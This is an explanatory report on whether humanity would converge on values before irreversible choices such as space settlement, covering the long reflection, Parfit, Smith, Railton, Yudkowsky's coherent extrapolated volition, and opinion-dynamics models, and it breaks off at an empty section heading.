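# Moral consensus before irreversible decisions, and what lasting disagreement could mean for extinction and large-scale suffering

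## The question: what must be agreed, by whom, and before which decisions

Moral philosophers and people who study humanity's long-term future ask how far humanity would come to agree about values if it reflected on them first, and whether it ought to wait for that agreement before making choices that later generations could not undo. The settlement of space is the standard example. Suppose people become able to reach other galaxies. Some want ordinary flourishing lives there, with families, friendships and art. Others want to fill the same galaxies with as much bliss as the available matter and energy can support, perhaps in minds that look nothing like human ones. If settlers commit every galaxy to one plan, those who favoured the other lose nearly everything they hoped for, and after long enough nobody could reverse the choice.

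Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one way out. The people who want ordinary lives keep the Milky Way. The others, whom the essay assumes are total utilitarians who judge a future by the sum of wellbeing in it, receive every other galaxy within reach. A single galaxy has plenty of room for ordinary lives, so both groups get a future close to the best they could imagine. Each group gives up little because the two want such different amounts. A bargain would be much harder to reach between two groups that each wanted every galaxy, and this one would not satisfy anyone who thought the bliss worlds were a moral disaster wherever they were.

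A decision is irreversible if later generations could not undo its main effects. The usual candidates are decisions about settling space, who controls the most powerful technologies, and what kinds of minds to create. Such a decision may lead to lock-in, a state in which particular values, rulers or institutions stay fixed for a very long time through technology or entrenched power.

### The long reflection

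The best-known proposal for handling these decisions is the long reflection, a period in which a secure humanity works out what is valuable before it acts irreversibly. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill set out the idea in a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then, with far greater intelligence and knowledge than people have now, it would put off settling the stars for tens of thousands of years while it studied what is of value. MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating the question for 10,000 years.

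The argument for such a long delay is that it would be short relative to a civilisation's lifespan. MacAskill compared it to the thought that anyone would give to choosing a career. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life. The reason to delay at all is that even careful thinkers have made grave moral errors. Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. Kant argued early for universal democracy but also believed that the races differed in moral worth. People alive today are probably making equally grave errors without noticing, and settlers would carry those errors with them. *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay, suggests that settlers who had left a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and that settlers leaving now might spread factory farming.

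The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, soon took up the idea. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) described a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value". They listed as research questions whether humanity is, or ever will be, in a situation that calls for such a period, and how anyone would organise it.

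In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the long reflection the second stage of a three-stage plan, which *What is existential security?* quotes. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that it reduces the danger of permanent catastrophe and keeps it low. It then reflects, and finally it sets about achieving its potential. Ord's version would take up less of people's lives than the picture of 10 billion debaters suggests. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages in which he proposes a period of "centuries (or more)" and compares it to the Renaissance, since ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue meanwhile. People would not have to finish reflecting before taking bold and possibly irreversible steps, but before each one they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at.

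Estimates of the time required run from Ord's centuries to the million years that MacAskill mentioned in a second 2018 interview, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that reflection with the help of AI might achieve more in a few years than unaided people could in a thousand. MacAskill has since included the long reflection in a broader idea called viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be, and treats the long reflection as one proposal for what such a state might look like.

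### Four things that people call agreement

A call for consensus can mean several different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The agreement could be about facts. Two neighbours who disagree about legalising euthanasia may share all the same values and differ only about how it would affect elderly patients. Better evidence could settle their disagreement, and Forethought accepts that much apparent moral disagreement is of this kind.

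People may agree on what is ultimately valuable, meaning what is worth having for its own sake. Two people could accept the same complete description of a mind in constant bliss, with no friends, no projects and no knowledge of the world, and still disagree about whether its life is the best possible one or a sad waste. Moral convergence means that people who start from different views come to agree, after reflection, on what is ultimately valuable. Philosophers often put the question in terms of idealised values, the values a person would hold after reflecting with full information and no errors of reasoning.

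Agreement in motivation requires more than agreement in moral belief. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. In an example from Forethought, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see any justification for putting their partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. Few people would return the present for that reason. Internalists hold that a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation, and externalists deny this. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because people who expect an unwelcome conclusion can decline to think the matter through.

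Finally, people may agree on a policy or a procedure while they differ about everything else. According to a summary of the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill has compared this with the American Constitutional Convention, whose delegates set a process that left room for experiment without trying to fix the outcome. He floated another agreement of this kind in a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. Each of 10 billion people would get an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and could trade it. People could accept this without agreeing on what the galaxies are for. He thought the result would be pretty good, but worried that if one moral view is correct, many of the owners might not discover it.

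A procedure therefore requires much less of people than convergence on values does, though enough of them must still follow what was agreed. Convergence also achieves little if the people who converge don't want to act.

### Shared means, different ends

Nearly everyone, across religions and political parties, wants health and wealth. People can agree on this without sharing basic values, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. The political philosopher John Rawls called such things primary goods, meaning goods that rational people want whatever else they want. A monk and a racing driver, for example, both have reason to want working lungs. Agreement on primary goods is therefore easy to mistake for agreement on basic values.

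The same holds for rival theories of wellbeing. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience, while preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. For now, both would recommend nearly the same measures, such as curing diseases and relieving poverty, because sick and poor people tend to be both unhappy and unable to get what they want. Forethought argues that this agreement depends on limited technology. Once people can shape minds and surroundings as they like, hedonists might favour an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any preferences, which preference theorists would see little value in. MacAskill had already predicted in 2018 that the two schools would probably have quite different views of the best arrangement of the world once technical limits were gone.

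Present agreement about means is thus weak evidence of agreement about ends, though it is still valuable in itself. *Viatopia* extends Rawls's idea from persons to societies and lists goods that a society could use whatever future its members prefer, including scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People could pursue all of these together for a long time before their ends led them to want different things. Problems begin when one group's best future rules out another's, which is most likely to happen when a decision is irreversible.

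### Whether there is a right answer to find

The value of moral consensus depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On their view, slavery was wrong even in societies where everyone approved of it, much as the Earth went round the Sun before anyone believed it did. Antirealists deny that there are such moral truths. Many of them are subjectivists, who tie right and wrong to what a person prefers, or would prefer after suitable reflection.

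If moral realism is true, there is an external standard for moral views, and all of humanity could agree and still be wrong. Subjectivists reject such a standard, so they can accept that two people might still disagree after flawless reflection without either being mistaken. MacAskill, who leans towards realism, said in 2018 that he hoped well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that there is. Convergence would be much weaker evidence that a correct view exists, since people might agree because they share a biology or an upbringing, or because they relied on the same advisers.

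Readers who find this dispute obscure can instead make a prediction, as Forethought suggests. Would humans, aliens and AI systems reach the same ethical views under good conditions despite very different starting points, or would only beings with similar starting points agree?

### Extinction and suffering

These decisions affect two kinds of danger. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Precipice*, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and an existential risk as the risk of one. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation would also count, as would a political or economic system that trapped humanity in a very bad condition for good. Ord put the chance that humanity fails to make it through this century at about one in six.

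A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. That threshold is high, given that people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. The victims might be humans, animals or, if they can feel, artificial minds. This could happen even in a civilisation that is rich, stable and in no danger of dying out.

The two risks overlap, since a permanent dystopia full of misery is an instance of both, but extinction is an instance of only one. Someone who expects the future to hold immense happiness and achievement would see extinction as among the worst possible outcomes, because it would prevent all of that. People with a suffering-focused view give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. They may consider extinction less bad than survival in a future with suffering on an astronomical scale, because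 an empty universe contains no suffering. Greaves and colleagues list the expected value of humanity's continued existence as an open question, noting that on some value systems the future may hold more bad than good.

One reply is that humanity should survive first and settle the matter later. If reflection eventually vindicates the suffering-focused view, descendants could choose not to colonise space, or to do so with great care. This reply appeals to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA excerpts, answers that option value protects people in the situation where they need it least, because a future controlled by careful, compassionate thinkers would avoid most of the horrors anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return and such thinkers never gain control. He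 grants that option value counts for something, but not enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives only a small probability to the more hopeful moral views. People who agree on all the relevant probabilities could therefore still disagree about which danger to tackle first.

### Who has to agree, and how many

MacAskill's reference to 10 billion debaters suggests that everyone takes part. MichaelA doubted that he meant this, and supposed that many people would contribute only indirectly, for instance by keeping the economy going. Forethought asks about convergence among most people with power. This test is less democratic but more realistic, because if a handful of rulers control the decision, agreement among everyone else may not change it. Some of those with most at stake, such as animals and people not yet born, cannot take part. MacAskill thought it reckless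 to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments while people kept the judgement, at least until a slow, gradual handover.

In this report, a "large majority" means agreement among about two thirds to 99 in 100 people, and "near-unanimity" means agreement among more than 99 in 100. These thresholds are working conventions that aren't established in the literature, and nothing changes sharply at either one. Ord comes closest to a numerical standard. He suggests that choices that would close off many others might require a large supermajority, as constitutional amendments often do. Even if 99 in 100 of MacAskill's debaters agreed, 100 million people would remain unpersuaded, and what they could do with their share of power matters as much as their number.

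People take four positions on this question. The most hopeful is that nearly everyone would come to share the same values if they reflected for long enough in good enough conditions. Sceptics expect deep disagreement to survive even among people who have all the facts and reason without mistakes. Advocates of compromise think that division and trade can replace agreement, because people with different values can often each get most of what they want. Some critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea", think humanity should not seek such a consensus at all.

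## The view that reflection would bring nearly everyone to agree

Some philosophers expect that people who reflected for long enough, with all the facts and without bias, would arrive at nearly the same values. If they are right, and if people would act on what they learned, it matters much less who holds power when humanity makes its irreversible decisions. Even a dictator would in time work out what is valuable and pursue it. Forethought rejects this conclusion, but was surprised by how many readers of its draft essay accepted it.

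### Parfit's convergence claim

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit stated the view most carefully in *On What Matters* (2011). He imagined people who know every relevant fact that is not itself about values or reasons, mean the same thing by words such as "wrong" and "ought", and have understood the relevant arguments and thought them over carefully. No distorting influence, such as self-interest or a fear of losing face, affects their judgement. Parfit predicted that such people would hold similar beliefs about what matters and what they have reason to do.

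In some versions of his claim, Parfit said only that "nearly all" people would agree, as Janaway points out in *Attitudes to suffering*. That wording allows for ordinary human error, and similar beliefs need not match in every detail. Parfit meant the claim as an empirical prediction, though nobody can test it. It is a real prediction only if a distorting influence can be identified without looking at the conclusion it leads to. If holding an unusual moral view counted as proof of distortion, all undistorted people would agree by definition.

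Much of Parfit's view depended on this agreement, because he believed in truths about reasons that people can recognise only by intuition, not by observation or from the meanings of words. He used "intuition" to mean an ability to tell what is plausible after careful thought. If people in ideal conditions still disagreed, each would have to explain why their own intuitions were reliable when everyone else's were not, and Parfit saw no good explanation. He concluded that if nobody can recognise such truths, nobody can rationally believe that there are any. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, quotes his warning that in that case "morality might be an illusion".

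Parfit was hopeful because he thought much disagreement had causes that reflection could remove, such as false precision. Two people may argue for years over whether a life of great art is better than a life of great friendship when in fact neither is better. *On What Matters Volume 2 by Derek Parfit* (2021), a blog post, reproduces a passage in which he says that people who saw how imprecise many such truths are would often stop disagreeing. He admitted that such agreement was a long way off, since moral thinking was "still in its childhood".

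Parfit's best example of a belief that people already share was that suffering is bad in itself for the person who suffers. He also thought it bad from an impartial point of view, though he knew that some people make an exception for deserved punishment. Friedrich Nietzsche, who praised suffering as the source of every human advance, looks like a counterexample. Parfit replied that Nietzsche contradicted himself and was struggling to come to terms with his own pain. *Nietzsche's Mountain* (2017), a chapter in the third volume of *On What Matters*, repeats that for most of his life Nietzsche did not really think suffering good in itself. Janaway disagrees, and reads Nietzsche as holding that people have reason to want suffering that they can turn into growth and reason not to want suffering that stays meaningless, so suffering as such has no fixed value. A view like that could survive reflection.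 Even if it did not, agreement that suffering is bad would leave open how much happiness could make up for it, and people with suffering-focused views disagree with most others about that.

Parfit also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories give the same verdicts. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and consequentialists ask which would make things go best. He compared their followers to climbers on different sides of one mountain. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants the shared verdicts for the sake of argument but objects that the theories still differ on why an act is wrong. That difference may matter little for a decision about settling space. A larger gap is that two people could both accept the shared principle, which is to follow whatever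 rules would make things go best, and still want quite different things done with a galaxy.

### Rational desires and real interests

Parfit's claim concerns beliefs. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith made the bolder claim that the desires of fully rational people would converge. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. They are also free of depression and apathy, and they want their desires to form a coherent and justified whole. Smith thought that without convergence there would be no reasons that could justify anyone's actions.

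An obvious difficulty is that some people prefer beer and others wine, and no amount of reasoning seems likely to change that. Smith answered that a taste is part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to visit the wine bar. Sobel contrasts tastes with ideals, using an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach and would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, but wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy cruelty. Smith's convergence therefore requires rational people to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and then to share all their ideals. Sobel thinks this is far too much to expect. He also finds it hard to believe that nobody would have a reason to avoid pain if rational people failed to converge.

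Smith's condition for moral rightness is stricter than near-unanimity. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* observes that it requires everyone to agree, so one perfectly rational criminal with no wish to reform would defeat it. Smith no longer relies on the argument. In Smith (2024), *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he writes that the route he took in his earlier book leads to "a dead end", though he still believes that morality rests on reason and now hopes to derive its requirements from what it is to be an agent.

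In "Moral Realism" (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton started from people's interests. He described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk because it comforted him at home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and a fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. Railton then defined what is morally right as what people would rationally approve if they had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Philosophers call this approach naturalistic because psychology and social science could study facts of this kind.

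Railton also suggested how societies might move towards such facts. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group grows discontented and resists, which creates pressure to change the rules. This can work without any reflection. However, it protects only those who can resist. Forethought notes that chickens cannot organise or strike, and that engineers might design digital minds that never complain. Railton also allowed that a rational person could have no reason to act morally. His account therefore gives some reason to expect fairer rules among people who can resist, but much less reason to expect everyone to want the same future.

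Parfit's exchanges with other philosophers offer a small case of convergence. He was troubled that brilliant colleagues had read his arguments and remained unpersuaded. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he used the book to argue that Railton and Gibbard nearly agreed with him after all. Other critics made clear that they thought he was simply wrong.

### Four reasons to expect agreement

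Much moral argument is really argument about facts, as with the neighbours who disagreed about euthanasia. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, notes that other disputes may be only apparent. One society may accept polygamy and another condemn it because they live in different conditions, while both apply the same deeper principle. Full information would end such disputes if both sides share the same underlying values, but it is uncertain how often they do. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1950s, thought they differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes in ways that no difference in factual belief could explain. Better knowledge would probably bring wide agreement on policy where people share values, but it could not create those shared values.

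People also reason badly. Self-interest makes them resist views that would condemn their own conduct, and they may lack the imagination to see a situation from another side. Forethought considers what would follow if many disputes came from "transparent" errors, which people recognise as soon as someone points them out. Advanced AI could point out a great many of these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and has suggested that philosophy moves slowly because human brains are poorly suited to it.

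Removing errors brings people to agree only if reasoning without errors leads them all to the same view. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their mistakes tend to cancel out because the ox has a single weight. In ethics, two people who make no mistakes may still start from different basic values, and consistency leaves many ethical questions open. On its own, then, this argument supports expecting only a narrower range of views, perhaps with a large majority near the middle. It supports near-unanimity only if there is also a moral truth that people can detect, or if their starting points were already close together.

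One argument compares ethics with mathematics. Newton and Leibniz independently discovered the calculus, presumably because there was something there to find, and if there are moral truths, people who reflect carefully should likewise come to agree on them. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that belief in God had held back moral reasoning, so non-religious ethics was still very young. He said that nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do in mathematics, and that it was not irrational to have high hopes. This is the most ambitious of the arguments because, if it works, it should apply to aliens and AI systems as well as humans, however different their starting points.

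Rosen doubts that religion prevented people from reasoning about ethics, since most Western Christians have held that God commands what people can recognise as good by their own reason. He adds that non-religious people are themselves divided over justice, equality and questions of life and death. He also asks how anyone could tell whose intuitions are clear and whose are clouded. Mathematicians can answer the equivalent question by checking a proof step by step.

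Smith supported this view by arguing that moral debate has tended to end in agreement. Sobel replies that much of that agreement came from religious authority, bad logic, or arguments put to people who were in no position to object. Smith needed a series of cases in which very different cultures came to agree for good reasons. The wider history of moral change is a separate and larger body of evidence.

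The last of the four arguments relies on experience. Someone who has felt a red-hot iron, one of Parfit's favourite examples, knows without any theory that the pain was bad. The value of great happiness may be just as plain to those who feel it, in which case anyone who doubted the value of a blissful life could settle the matter by living one for a day. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu has defended hedonism in a similar way, arguing that people learn that pleasure is good by attending to what it feels like.

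This argument works only if the feeling itself contains evidence of its value and people can read that evidence correctly. A person in bliss may be a poor judge of its value, because bliss, like drunkenness, may impair judgment. Forethought adds that if antirealism is true, experiences have no objective feature that shows how valuable they are. The argument is strongest for extreme pain, where it might persuade nearly everyone. It does much less to show that only experience matters, or how many hours of mild pleasure would outweigh an hour of agony.

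### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on AI safety, proposed that programmers give a machine far more intelligent than themselves the goal of working out what humanity would want after growing wiser, and acting on that. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in an important sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this want Fred's volition.

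The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". A person's wish to be better can override a present desire. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the desire once his hatred faded, the AI should exclude that desire from its extrapolation.

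These predictions would often be unreliable, and Yudkowsky named three ways they could be. Spread means a person might turn out to want any of several things. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and at long distance they would be unable to understand it.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. The strength and clarity of a preference would matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Blocking an outcome would take less agreement than bringing one about. Suppose it is 80% likely that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could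 understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

The AI should leave options open and wait where humanity's wishes diverge or depend on choices it has not yet made. If the AI found those wishes too chaotic to predict, it should suspend its work and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way.

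Yudkowsky had several reasons for this caution. He thought that programmers have no special right to decide humanity's future, and that their moral views are likely to contain errors as bad as those of earlier centuries. He also wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI's instructions. He imagined members of al-Qaeda writing such an AI while sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They might agree to consult the reflective wishes of all humanity because they would expect reflection to lead everyone to Islam. Yudkowsky did not expect this, but he could accept the same procedure too.

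Yudkowsky did not predict near-unanimity, and thought it "quite unlikely" that a single grand moral theory was waiting for everyone to find. Under his proposal, the less people would agree, the less the AI would do, and its inaction would favor some people over others. For example, leaving distant galaxies empty would suit people who fear what settlers might create there and disappoint those who hope to fill them with happy lives. Yudkowsky also noted in the essay that if every change needed broad agreement, the programmers' first attempt might become almost impossible to replace. He therefore suggested that the rules about coherence might belong to a later stage, and that a strong enough majority might be able to rewrite the starting instructions.

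### What formal results add

Some mathematical results appear to show that reasonable people must end up agreeing. The best known is a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before they see any evidence. They then learn different things and update their probabilities correctly. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, those probabilities must be equal.

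For example, two doctors with the same training could disagree because they have seen different test results. One has seen a blood test and thinks a patient is 80% likely to have an infection, while the other has seen a scan and thinks the chance is 30%. Each doctor's figure gives the other a clue about the result behind it, and their figures converge as they keep revising and exchanging them.

The theorem supports the hope that honest people who share a prior could settle their factual disputes. It does not extend to differences in what they want. One person may long for a galaxy of blissful minds that another dreads, even if both know exactly what it would be like. A moral realist could reply that "this galaxy would be good" is also either true or false, so people can assign it a probability, and the theorem would then apply to those who share a prior about morality. But people brought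 up in different traditions usually have different priors, and whether reflection could overcome that difference is what is in dispute.

In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people can come to agree without any evidence. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, and everyone can influence everyone else directly or through others, the group reaches a consensus.

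Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose what percentage of the reachable galaxies to leave empty permanently. Ana and Chloe talk only to Ben, and each gives half the weight to her own view and half to his. Ben gives half the weight to his own view and a quarter to each of theirs.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
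| 4 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 |

The gap between Ana and Chloe halves in every round, and all three end at 30. That is lower than the plain average of their opening views, about 33, because both women listen to Ben, which makes his opening view count twice as much as either of theirs.

Now suppose that Chloe stays at 80 whatever the others say. After ten rounds Ana is at about 63 and Ben at about 68, and both keep rising towards 80. With one stubborn member, this group still converges, but on her view, whether or not she is right. If Ana also refuses to move from 0, Ben settles at 40 and the three never agree.

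People are rarely that immovable. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in 1990 in which each person can give some permanent weight to the opinion they started with. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all give half the weight to their opening opinions and half to the averaging, they settle at about 8, 25 and 62, which is closer together than they began. When people hold on to different starting points in this way, a gap remains however long they talk. A group that does reach consensus by averaging may do so without anyone learning anything.

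### Knowing what is right and not wanting it

Even if moral realism is true and nearly everyone discovers the correct view, they might not act on it. Forethought considers this a serious danger, because the correct view could be very strange and might require people to give up much of what they love.

Internalists reply that someone who says they ought to share their galaxies, but feels no inclination to do so, doesn't really believe it. Smith's version allows for weakness: a person who believes they must do something either feels some motivation to do it or is being irrational. On this view, fully rational people would want to do what they believed right, so agreement in belief would bring agreement in motivation. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that Smith's defence of this requirement of rationality fails.

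Even if Smith is right about fully rational people, the people who make irreversible decisions will not be fully rational. Having some motivation to do what is right may also not be enough when a ruler would lose power or a family would lose its home. And people can still refuse to hear out an unwelcome argument.

People with only a weak desire to do good might still do a lot of it if they were rich enough. Selfish wants usually have a limit, so someone a billion times richer than people today could satisfy them all and spend the rest on doing good. Forethought takes this argument seriously but notes that the behavior of today's billionaires offers little evidence for it. Their combined wealth of about $16 trillion might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as a desire to collect galaxies.

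Whether reflection would bring people to agree depends largely on what they cared about beforehand. Someone who helps the poor because they care about poor people may carry on even after learning that another cause matters more, while someone who helps the poor because they want to do whatever is best would switch. Forethought doubts that many people today have the second motive. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may also fail to convince them today, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would not have grasped the case for online privacy. They would have to trust the conclusions of a wiser self without following the reasoning, and most people have shown little wish to do that.

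## The view that deep disagreement would survive reflection

Sceptics about convergence can hold that many people would still want different futures after a million years of reflection, even with all the facts and no mistakes in reasoning. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue for this view in detail in *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought.

### What would have to converge

They think it unlikely that humanity will reach "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". "Widespread" means that most people with power agree. "Accurate" means that those people correctly understand what makes the future good. Antirealists can substitute another standard for correctness, such as the one MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures*, the preferences a person would have after an ideal process of reflection. "Motivational" means that people want to bring about whatever is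 best, and would change their plans if they learned that they had been wrong about it. If every government energetically pursued the same mistaken ideal, the convergence would be widespread and motivational but not accurate.

The standard for success is also demanding. MacAskill calls a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, meaning the one humanity would get if things went better than in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would reach even half that value. The harm from lasting disagreement depends heavily on this assumption, because if many different futures were nearly as good as the best, people could go on disagreeing without losing much.

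Sobel distinguishes thin agreement from thick agreement. Two people agree thinly if they both want to listen to music. Their agreement is much thicker if they both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Any two people probably have some thin agreement. Nearly everyone may want a happy future, but people deciding how to fill a galaxy also need to agree on which experiences to create, and in what kinds of mind.

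### If there is a moral truth, and if there is none

If moral realism is true, careful people have moral facts to discover, and Forethought thinks they would be more likely to reach the same beliefs. But the truth might strike most of them as alien, and they might then refuse to learn it or act on it, as the previous section described.

Any estimate of how alien the moral truth would be is a guess. Realists who trust intuition, as Parfit did, have some reason to expect a less alien truth, because if people can detect it through intuition, it presumably wouldn't seem wholly foreign to them. Realists who distrust intuition lack this reason, but they also have less reason to expect people to find the truth at all.

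Subjectivism largely aligns what is right with what people want, but it makes agreement between people less likely. In its simplest form, it holds that one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. From your point of view, accurate convergence would then mean that everyone else came to share your present preferences. This cannot happen for everybody at once, partly because many preferences are about oneself. For example, each person cares far more about not starving than about preventing starvation in general.

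A more careful subjectivist appeals to idealised values. These could still converge if there were one correct way of idealising. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that such objective standards exist, and someone who preferred a different way of reflecting would have no reason to adopt the supposedly correct one. If everyone starts from their own values and reflects in their own way, Forethought sees no reason to expect them to reach a single view.

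### Why people who agree today may part

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whatever directions they choose. After 100 miles, they may be far apart even if their directions differ only slightly. If the difference is one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may show only that they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

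The walkers would not necessarily end up far apart. If they turned at random after every metre, they would typically be only about half a kilometre apart after 100 miles, because most of their steps would cancel out. If the land sloped down to a single valley and people tended to walk downhill, they would all meet at the bottom. People who expect moral convergence think that good arguments would draw people together as the slope does. The analogy explains why present agreement is weak evidence of agreement after reflection, but it gives no reason to think that moral arguments lack this effect.

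Technology could take people much further from their starting views as they reflect. Some people might stay roughly human, while others might enhance their bodies or copy their minds into computers and then rewrite the copies. They might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

Some present moral agreement comes from pressure to conform rather than from reflection. People who voice unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate with others. The Mormon Church once treated polygamy as a defining practice. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president Wilford Woodruff announced a revelation that the church should give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who depended less on their neighbours' goodwill might feel less need to conform.

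People who agree on moral priorities now might disagree later. Hedonists and preference theorists, for example, both want to cure diseases but would build very different worlds. If each school listed the improvements it wants in order of priority, both lists would start with easily curable diseases and go on to extreme poverty. The two schools could work together for as long as their lists matched, perhaps for centuries, but eventually they would reach an item on which they differ. If that choice is irreversible, one school would lose any chance of the future it considers best.

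In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Every line follows the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so passengers travelling within that stretch can board any train. Beyond it, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Stronger technology separates two goals this sharply only if the correlation between them weakens at the extremes. Suppose hedonists and preference theorists each score a million possible lives, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9 throughout. The hedonists' favourite life would score nearly five standard deviations above the average on their own scale and, on average, about 4.4 above on the preference theorists' scale, so the preference theorists would lose little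 by accepting it. They would lose nearly everything only if the correlation disappeared among extreme lives, as it might if the most blissful minds had no preferences. Carlsmith accepts that anyone who relies on this argument needs to explain much more about when and why such correlations fail.

### Ten open questions

Suppose two people reflect and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. The best experiences may be ones nobody has had. Carlsmith imagines such people splitting into camps that want "hedonium-1" or "hedonium-2", where hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

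People who are not utilitarians face further questions, such as whether anything besides wellbeing matters and exactly how fast extra amounts of a good lose their value. Forethought calls these questions "free parameters" and doubts that people with different intuitions would all answer them the same way. But some of these questions become factual once others are settled. For example, if two people agree on what happiness is, the facts determine which machine produces the most of it.

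Small chances of disagreement on individual moral questions can make full agreement unlikely. Suppose that ethics has ten open questions, and that two people who have reflected have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Chance of matching on each question | Chance of matching on all 10 | Chance of matching on all 50 |
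|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Even in the top row, each question could have a large majority behind one answer. If each question has two possible answers, a 90% chance that two random people match means about 95% of people give the more popular answer. But only about 58% of people, less than two thirds, would give the popular answer to all ten questions.

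People who expect convergence deny that the answers are independent. If careful people answer all ten questions by the same sound method, someone who gets the first one right will probably get the others right too. In the extreme case, where two people agree on either everything or nothing, the chance of full agreement stays at 90%. Realists may add that 90% is far too low for people who can detect a moral truth. The answers might also be linked even if there is no moral truth, since a person who decides that only experience matters has settled several questions at once. Near-unanimity therefore requires either that the answers be linked or that people agree almost perfectly on each question.

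### Choosing how to reflect

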